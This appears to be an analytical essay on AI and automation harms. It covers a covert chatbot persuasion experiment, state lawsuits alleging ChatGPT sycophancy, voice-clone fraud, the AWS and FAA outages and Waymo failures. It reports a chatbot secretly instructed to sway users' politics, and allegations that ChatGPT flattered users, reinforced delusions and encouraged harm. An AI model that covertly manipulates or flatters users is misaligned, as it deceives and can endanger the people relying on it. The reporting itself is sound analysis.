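In these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through an argument. Few people would choose to do that, so a company that wanted to change its users' politics might instead slip arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used the same chatbot without those instructions. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

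| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Equivalent shift in support for a policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is so small that it is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

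The result does not show that secrecy weakens an argument, because the two treatments differed in how much argument people received as well as in whether they knew about it. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy, and so never hear the argument. Secrecy probably makes an argument more persuasive when people do hear it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which disclosing that a chatbot intended to persuade made it less persuasive on every issue. A label saying only that the user was talking to an AI made little difference.

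A chatbot that persuades covertly can wait for its topic to come up and rarely get to argue, or it can keep raising the topic and risk users noticing. One that persuades openly has to find people willing to listen. People's limited attention constrains both, and making a model more persuasive doesn't get it more attention.

This would help explain why so little of the effect has appeared outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were a superhuman persuader in practice, there should be signs of it by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. During the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns experimented with AI that texts voters, occasionally to persuade them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). The absence of visible effects is weak evidence that there are none, though, because a shift of one or two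 points would be very hard to detect amid everything else that affects an election.

Small shifts can also matter. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice at less than one percentage point, yet parties spend heavily on it. If a company with hundreds of millions of users could move them all by one point on an issue, it would have roughly the influence of a large advertising campaign, at almost no cost and without anyone knowing. That would be a good reason to let outsiders audit the instructions that companies give their chatbots. But a one-point shift is much smaller than the change people fear when they worry that AI could secretly transform a country's opinions, and the best current evidence is against AI having that much influence.

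The evidence is weaker on harm to individuals. An average shift of one point among thousands of people is a poor guide to how a chatbot affects someone who talks to it for hours each night about whether his family is plotting against him. He already gives the chatbot his attention, raises the dangerous topic himself, and may have nobody who contradicts it. An experiment on economic policy would not detect harm to him, even if it were severe.

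### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Several government lawsuits against OpenAI centre on harm of this kind. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue the company. Its attorney general alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The allegations appear in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

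On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states also allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports an allegation that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings.

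The states argue that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about these risks. They want damages, civil penalties and court orders requiring the company to change how ChatGPT works. In some of the suits, they also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and reminders to take a break, but conceded that no system can be perfect. It said it would keep working with experts on safeguards and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections.

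These are all claims by one side in a lawsuit, not findings by a court. The GPT-4o episode supports part of the states' case. It shows that OpenAI used approval as a reward, that this produced a chatbot that could reinforce negative emotions, and that the company released it despite some testers' doubts. It doesn't support the claim that OpenAI wanted an overly agreeable chatbot. The company says the sycophancy was unintended, and it withdrew the update four days after the rollout began, even though users had liked the new model in tests.

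That update also can't explain most of the alleged harm, because it was available for less than a week. The states would have to show that other versions were too agreeable as well. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida's complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is some evidence that ChatGPT was too agreeable, but "yes" is the right answer to many questions. A better measure would be how often the chatbot agreed with users who were wrong.

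Proving that the chatbot caused what happened to a particular person will be harder still. Transformer writes that GPT-4o's sycophancy may have played a significant role in several suicides. People in severe distress are more likely to confide in a chatbot, so a transcript of a disturbing conversation alone cannot show that the person would have been safe without the chatbot. Comparing similar users who happened to have different versions of the model could provide stronger evidence. OpenAI has the records for such a comparison, but outside researchers generally do not.

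### Cloned voices and faces

Fraud with cloned voices and faces is common in databases of AI incidents. In these cases a person does the deceiving, and the AI supplies only the imitation. A fraudster takes a short recording of someone's voice, perhaps from a video on social media. Software extracts the features that make the voice recognisable, such as pitch, accent and rhythm, and can then read out any script in that voice. Similar software can put one person's face on another's during a video call.

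The fraudster still has to choose a victim, invent an emergency and set up an account to receive the money. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and several colleagues. All of them were fakes, and the employee transferred about $25 million to the fraudsters.

The software in such a case does not need to understand money, companies or what the victim is thinking. Before voice cloning existed, fraudsters already tricked elderly people by phoning them and pretending to be a grandson in trouble, relying on a bad line and the victim's panic to hide the wrong voice. Cloning makes the story more convincing and lets the fraudster impersonate people the victim knows well. If a language model also handles the conversation, one fraudster can call far more people.

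Ordinary precautions still work against scams that use copied voices. A company can require staff to confirm any large payment by calling the person back on a number they already have, and a family can agree on a password. Neither requires anyone to tell a real voice from a copy, so both will keep working as the copies improve.

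## Outages in infrastructure run by automation

Many of the programs that run infrastructure act too quickly for a person to step in and catch a mistake, as someone can by phoning back before a large payment. A mistake in one of these programs can disrupt thousands of organisations at once, even if the program isn't intelligent. An outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025, for example, involved no AI.

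### How an address record went empty

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and storage to companies that run websites and apps. Late on 19 October 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in its Northern Virginia region, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. It interrupted Amazon's own video and music streaming and severely disrupted the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS explained what went wrong in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*.

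Before a program can connect to DynamoDB, it has to look up the service's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which change all the time as AWS adds machines and others break. Nobody could keep them up to date by hand, so AWS automated the job. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Other programs, called Enactors, copy the latest plan into the DNS records. AWS ran three Enactors independently in separate locations, so that the others could carry on if one failed.

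Before an Enactor starts work, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes any plans much older than its own. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they erased DynamoDB's main record on 19 October. The plan numbers in this timeline are made up.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | DynamoDB's main record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than the last plan applied, and starts | Has not started | Plan 99 |
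| 2 | Keeps retrying other records after unusual delays | Applies plan 140 to every record | Plan 140 |
| 3 | Reaches the main record and writes plan 100, because its check came before plan 140 | Starts the clean-up | Plan 100 |
| 4 | Carries on | Deletes plan 100 as far out of date | Empty |

Because the record was empty, systems could not look up DynamoDB's address. Deleting the plan in use also prevented any Enactor from applying a new one, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

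Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first. Here it also depended on how late the slow Enactor was. Suppose the clean-up deletes every plan more than k generations older than the newest. If a late Enactor writes plan n over plan m, the record survives when m − n ≤ k and becomes empty when m − n > k. With k = 20, writing plan 135 over plan 140 would have left a slightly outdated list of machines, which the next update would probably have corrected. Shorter delays may therefore have done no visible harm, which could be why nobody had found the defect.

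Every program in this failure followed fixed rules that engineers had written. The failure involved no learned model, unlike the later incident with Amazon's coding agent Kiro. Under the independence test, the harm required only the ability to copy and delete records.

### Twelve more hours

Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. The disruption continued for almost twelve more hours because other systems had failed in the meantime.

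One was EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A management program checks in with each of EC2's physical servers every few minutes to renew a "lease", and AWS can start new virtual computers only on servers with a current lease. The check-ins relied on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since midnight. When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

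If the program can renew 100 leases a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes, it can clear a queue of 500. If 5,000 servers join the queue together, the last would have to wait 50 minutes, so most attempts would expire first and the retries would keep the queue full. The program would run at full capacity without making progress. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the management machines, which emptied the queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28.

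New virtual computers then started without working network connections, because the system that sends out network settings also had a backlog. A third system, which tests equipment and takes it out of service if it is unhealthy, tested the new computers before their connections worked. It removed healthy equipment when these tests failed, then put it back when the next test passed. The repeated switching overloaded the testing system, which led to more removals and left some customers with too little capacity. Engineers ended the cycle at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removals.

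Customers also had trouble getting help. The support website had moved to another region, as designed, but a system that supplies account information was sending it invalid responses, which locked out legitimate users until 2:40 a.m. AWS had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to return invalid responses. This gap matters for learned models, which usually keep responding when they are wrong.

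### The US outages of November 2026

A year later, so many American services failed within a few weeks that many people suspected a common cause. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI That Caused the Massive Outages*, lists failures at Microsoft, Apple, several banks, United Airlines and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a nationwide halt to flights. The evidence points to several causes, and AI had at most an indirect part in the outages that have been explained, so the headline overstates its role.

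In the best-documented case, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped nearly all departures on 13 November. Communications had become unstable at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

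The outage began at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress in testimony covered in Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians tried and failed to install a new network device there on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, a flaw in the fibre-optic line was still making the device hard to configure, but a technician forced the installation through. This set off a flood of messages that spread through the network, and controllers saw faults on their backup lines as well as their main ones.

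The companies involved dispute who was to blame. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that maintains the network, attributed the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. It did not mention a forced installation. HPE replied that its new device was not a router and had worked "exactly as it was configured", according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. Burke also reports that 68 similar installations had caused no problems, and that Bedford blamed a design flaw that appeared only when three elements combined. These accounts are compatible because, as at AWS, a device can do exactly what its settings require and still bring down the network around it.

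Some people suspected that SMART, an AI tool the FAA had recently introduced to help manage traffic, had caused the ground stop. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy ruled it out that evening (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). The tool gives controllers recommendations and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems they use to track aircraft. Duffy spoke before anyone knew the cause, but the later findings support his statement.

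### Patches for flaws that AI found

The explanation for the bank outages is less certain, but rushed patches (software changes that remove flaws) may have caused them. AI has become very good at finding flaws. Tangermann cites a report in which Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos had found more than ten thousand. Attackers can use similar models to find flaws, so companies hurry to install patches, and a hurried patch can break the system it is meant to protect.

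| Explanation | Who gave it |
| --- | --- |
| Fixes for flaws found by AI caused that week's widespread outages | Bank executives and the NSA, in talks with members of Congress, according to three unnamed sources |
| Organisations installed more patches at once than their systems could take | An unnamed congressional official |
| Urgent security patching related to AI caused recent bank glitches | Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, on the record |
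| New technology overwhelmed very old computer systems, and a cyberattack was very unlikely | Markwayne Mullin, Secretary of Homeland Security, on the record |

The first two come from a Washington Sun story. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes its opening. Other outlets repeated the story, which can make it look independently confirmed. Crosscheck's fact-check, *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), rated two of the story's claims unproven and one misleading, because official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it.

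Six days later, however, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported that Moynihan blamed security work. A bank's chief executive would rather blame that than neglected computers, but he was in a position to know, and he spoke under his own name. Rushed patches therefore probably caused some of the bank failures. The claim about the NSA's own outage still rests on unnamed sources. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, are about right to treat rushed patching as one of several causes and to list the flight stoppage separately, as a botched upgrade.

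Installing many patches can be risky even if each is fairly safe. If a bank installs 20 patches in a month and each independently has a 1% chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 200 patches, the chance is about 87%. If haste also doubles the risk of each of those 200 patches, it is about 98%.

This harm differs from the earlier ones because the AI worked well. The AI needed only a narrow skill, finding flaws in software, and people did the rest. A weaker model would have found fewer flaws and put less pressure on the banks. If AI stalls at today's level, the rush should ease as companies work through the backlog of old flaws. But if models keep getting better at finding flaws, they will keep finding ones that earlier models missed, whether or not they ever reach human level at anything else.

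### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of failures like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, in the sense that the structure of these systems will produce accidents sooner or later, however careful people are. A system is complex, in Perrow's sense, if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few chances to stop or try something else. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, the department can cancel the class, and the rest of the university carries on.

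It's hard to test whether such accidents are inevitable, since a system with a clean record may just not have failed yet. But Perrow's account fits the AWS outage well, including his warning that safety devices add complexity. AWS ran three Enactors for safety, and the failure required two of them, because one deleted a plan that another had just applied.

Air traffic is loosely coupled enough that it can be stopped when a system fails. When the network became unreliable, the FAA could keep planes on the ground, though this was expensive. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the halt as a precaution. More than 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, but Duffy said that controllers had procedures for inconsistent data, and they never lost radar or communications completely. Power grid operators cannot pause the grid in the same way, because supply has to match demand from one second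 to the next.

Automation tightens coupling partly by acting quickly. According to the FAA, the El Dorado device tried to connect about 1,000 times every four to five seconds. AWS's clean-up took effect immediately, while engineers needed 50 minutes to find the cause and more than an hour and a half after that to finish restoring the records. A program can repeat a mistake on every record before anyone checks, whereas a person working through the records one at a time may notice it after the first.

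Shared suppliers spread failures between organisations that seem to have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a hospital keeps copies of its records with three cloud services, each of which fails for its own reasons on 1% of days. If nothing connects them, all three fail together on one day in a million. But if all three use the same login system, and it fails on one day in a thousand, then the chance of losing everything on a given day is

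c + (1 − c)p³ = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.001,

where c is the chance that the shared system fails and p is the chance that each service fails by itself. That is about a thousand times the risk without the shared login, and adding a fourth service with the same login would barely reduce it.

Customers often cannot see such connections. During the AWS outage, some users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not log in from any region in the world because a defect made the software look up user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts in the US-East Region* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure, in September 2015, that also affected other services in the area.

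Recovery from an outage depends on people who can do the work themselves, and automation tends to erode that skill. As the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies with less and less practice. In December 2015, after hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, crews restored it within hours by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. This worked because the grid still had manual controls and staff who knew how to use them. It is hard to say how much skill operators elsewhere have lost, because the loss shows only when something goes wrong.

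### Learned models in power, water and transport

Operators are now adding learned models to systems like these. Power companies use them to forecast demand and wind and solar output, and water companies use them to find leaks and predict which pipes will burst. SMART provides recommendations for air traffic control. Many of these models are used only for advice, which limits the damage they can do as long as someone is able and willing to ignore bad advice.

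Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the United States is adopting AI in critical infrastructure faster than it is learning to manage the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. If a bank's model fails, a customer might get an unnecessary fraud alert, but if an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, people might lose power or water.

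AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps run, including data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid operator might rely on a forecasting model that runs in a data centre on the same grid, and lose the model in a blackout it was supposed to help manage. AWS had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when its engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could continue the recovery.

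Their main recommendation is that companies and federal and state governments build in resilience now, using methods that have already made other new technologies safer in critical systems. They argue that changing course will be difficult and extremely expensive once operators have built their work around AI. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to intervene. The argument about timing is persuasive. A utility can easily keep a manual control room while it still has the staff to run one, but rebuilding one ten years later would mean training people in work that nobody there remembers.

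Much of the other advice on AI in infrastructure is about attackers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates the malicious use of AI against infrastructure from failures of the AI that operators install. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, makes 18 recommendations for US policy and starts from the threat of AI-assisted attacks. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring their equipment. He runs Dragos, an industrial security firm, so he has an interest in saying so. Better defences against hackers would not have prevented the AWS outage, but a rehearsed plan for restoring service helps whatever the cause.

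Learned models could make such failures harder to detect and fix. An empty DNS record is an obvious fault, and once engineers had found it they could trace the rules that produced it. A demand forecast that is 8% too low can look normal until an evening when supply falls short. AWS could also correct the faulty rule in its code, whereas a model's blind spot can't be fixed by editing a particular line. Retraining the model may remove the blind spot or replace it with another. If many operators buy the same model, they also share its blind spots, as in the earlier example of the heatwave.

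There is little evidence yet of how often this happens. Neither the AWS outage nor the flight stoppage came from a learned model, so they show how automated systems fail, but any estimate of what learned models would add to the risk is partly guesswork. Still, these cases seem to weaken Ngo's reassurance that ordinary precautions would protect centralised services. AWS and the FAA both had backups and years of experience, yet they missed faults that appeared only in an unusual combination of circumstances.

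### Failures that automation prevents

People who run these systems could fairly reply that automation prevents far more failures than it causes. In Arkansas, a person forced through an installation that was visibly going wrong. A program that refused to activate a badly configured device would probably have kept the planes flying. Without automation, AWS could not maintain its DNS records. Every broken machine would cause a small outage until somebody noticed and edited the record, and some edits would be wrong.

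This is probably right about the average, but an average doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. If 50 hospitals each run their own computers, and staff mistakes cause two three-hour outages a year at each, together they lose 300 hours a year. If they all move to one automated service that fails once every five years for 15 hours, they lose an average of 150 hours a year. But all 50 are then down at once, and none can send its patients to another. A hospital manager could reasonably prefer either arrangement, depending on how well the hospital can run on paper for 15 hours.

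Nobody has the figures to make this comparison for real infrastructure, because an outage that automation prevents rarely leaves a record. AWS's response suggests that the company considers its automation worth keeping. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, but only until it had fixed the race condition and added protection against applying a wrong plan. It also decided to test its recovery process, slow incoming work when queues grow long, and limit how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among machines, can remove when health checks fail.

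These limits work without anyone predicting the next defect, and operators could put similar ones around a learned model. A grid operator could, for instance, require a person's approval before a forecasting model changes the planned supply by more than a set amount. But limits can also block or delay correct actions. If a large share of the machines really has failed, a cap on removals keeps some of the broken ones in service, and a grid operator waiting for approval may act too late on a correct forecast.

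## Driverless cars that fail in unfamiliar conditions

Driverless cars rely on learned models, unlike the systems behind the AWS outage and the halt to US flights. They have now driven far enough to show how such models fail. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest US fleet and provides more than half a million driverless rides a week. On city streets, its cars appear to be safer on average than human drivers. But when conditions change, many of them can fail in the same way on the same day.

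### Stalled cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm its choice before it proceeds, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

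Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 1,000 cars share a remote team that can answer 40 requests a minute, and each moving car reaches a dark traffic signal every two minutes.

| Share of dark signals where a car asks for help | Requests per minute if every car is moving | Cars stuck at any time | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 25 | Very few | Short |
| 1 in 10 | 50 | 200 | 5 minutes |
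| 1 in 5 | 100 | 600 | 15 minutes |

In the middle row, cars make more requests than the team can answer, so the queue grows. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when it reaches 200 cars. The 800 still moving then make 40 requests a minute, exactly as many as the team can answer, and each stuck car waits five minutes.

The real jam may have been worse than this arithmetic suggests, because a stopped car also blocks the cars behind it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. He thought such a jam might be hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent, since some cars have to move before others can. He also speculated that poor handling of the queue could have lengthened the delays. If the power cut had also taken down the mobile network, no car could have received help.

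Waymo paused its service and directed its cars to pull over. It then began sending them information about power outages so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests for human checks, but more cars will cross without one.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure.

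Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 cars for a software update. According to the recall notice, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's filing with the federal road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), states that every car able to drive itself had the new software by 29 June. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

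On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police slow the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

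On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

### Why rare conditions are hard to prepare for

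A learned driving system learns from examples, either recorded on the road or simulated, so it is prone to fail in conditions those examples don't cover. Collecting the missing examples by driving more is slow. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. If a condition occurs once in every 100 million miles, that distance would include fewer than three cases on average, with a 7% chance of including none. Any one condition this rare matters little on its own, but if there are 500 of them, a fleet would meet one about every 200,000 miles, and Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week.

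A fleet's mileage can also make it seem to have learned more than it has. The 7,000 crossings in December gave Waymo thousands of examples of a dark signal but only one of a citywide blackout. The cars could handle a dark signal, but Waymo had not prepared for so many cars meeting dark signals at once. Smaller outages had given little warning of this problem because the remote team could keep up during them.

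Simulation helps because engineers can generate thousands of flooded roads or misplaced cones, but they have to think of each condition first. Waymo argues that its cars have hundreds of human lifetimes of experience, counting simulation, and that their crash rates would not be so low if they couldn't handle difficult situations. This argument is convincing for the situations Waymo mentions, such as another driver running a red light, because its cars meet them regularly, but it is much less convincing for conditions that occur in a city once in ten years.

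These failures meet the independence test because they do not require general intelligence. A cruder car that stopped at every dark signal would have caused worse blockages in San Francisco. General ability might have prevented some of the failures. A person who has never seen a traffic break can usually work out that an officer weaving a police car across the lanes wants everyone to slow down. Driverless cars may keep lacking that kind of judgment if AI never reaches human level, so people who doubt that it will have more reason to take brittleness seriously.

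### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo counts its crashes, including those that were someone else's fault, from the reports it must file under federal rules. It compares them with police records of human crashes in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts the human figure upwards because people don't report about a third of them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), applied this method to the first 56.7 million miles.

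The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, carried out an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This let them compare similar crashes, since companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage.

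*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a third comparison, which uses insurance claims and covers 25.3 million miles.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo compared with human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
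| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes in which an airbag deployed | 82% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% fewer |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% fewer |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% fewer |

Waymo's figures imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, but its record relative to human drivers varies by measure and place. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller figure. In Austin, the IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was small.

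One objection is that driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined this using crashes above a fixed severity threshold from several companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. Empty cars also can't fully explain the IIHS result, because it includes crashes without injuries.

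Jang also found that in rear-end crashes above the threshold, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two are equally common. This suggests that the cars drive differently from humans, and that empty seats alone don't explain the low injury figures.

Bryan Reimer of MIT pointed out to Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software, so an average over 271 million miles partly describes versions no longer in use. He also thinks robotaxis should have to be far safer than people before they expand. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is a low standard. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable, but nobody records how many miles sober people drive. The insurance study is a partial answer, because Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent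 car models.

The comparison is limited mainly by what it leaves out. Waymo has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately, and the cities where it operates get little snow. Its figures cover only surface streets, not the freeways where the construction-zone failures happened. They include a stalled car only if something hits it, so the blackout could have stopped the whole fleet without changing the crash rate.

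### The same average in two different fleets

Even a complete average would not show how dangerous a fleet is. In one fleet of 1,000 cars, each car might have a 0.001 chance of stalling on a given day, independently of the others. In another fleet of the same size, there might be a 0.001 chance each day that a fault in the shared software stalls every car at once. Both fleets have an expected 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 stalled car a day.

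| On a given day | Cars stall independently | Cars all stall together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number stalled | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no car stalls | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more stall | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 stall | Effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The first fleet is a minor nuisance, with a car or two for a tow truck to deal with on most days. The second fleet blocks the city about once every three years, when far more cars stall than the tow trucks can reach.

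The second fleet also looks better for most of that time. It has a 69% chance of going a whole year without a stall, while the first fleet has about 365 stalls a year. A regulator who watched both for a year would probably make the mistake of approving the second fleet over the first.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. If p is each car's chance of stalling, n is the number of cars, and ρ is the correlation between any two cars' stalls, then the variance of the number stalled is

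np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 between the failures of any two cars makes the variance in the total number of failures about 11 times as large as it would be if the cars failed independently. This effect grows with the size of the fleet, so a small fleet is weak evidence of how a large one will fail.

Of the 16 Waymo construction-zone entries described above, 15 happened on three days, so they were clearly not independent. A closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next, because both run the same software, whereas human drivers differ in eyesight, attention and habits.

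### The dispute over the ban

The DMV's main argument is that the problem recurred. Its spokesperson said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions prompted by the 18 May incidents. The construction zones also contained workers, who have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

Waymo answered that the entries on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It has also pointed to its overall safety record. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association had made a similar argument in July, before the ban, when the IIHS study appeared. He told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these technologies on data from millions of miles, not on one viral video.

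Adkins is right about the general principle, but the data he had in mind exclude freeways. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. Even if the three entries on 5 November were independent, the absence of a collision in all three would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk as high as 63% per entry. The word "isolated" does not fit well either, because three cars entered the same closure five months after a recall for that fault.

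However, the DMV has not shown that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways overall. If they are as much safer there as they seem to be on city streets, a long ban will cause injuries, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. Waymo's cars have driven too few freeway miles to know yet. The order seems reasonable as a temporary measure, since it targets a specific hazard that an earlier fix did not remove and leaves city streets open.

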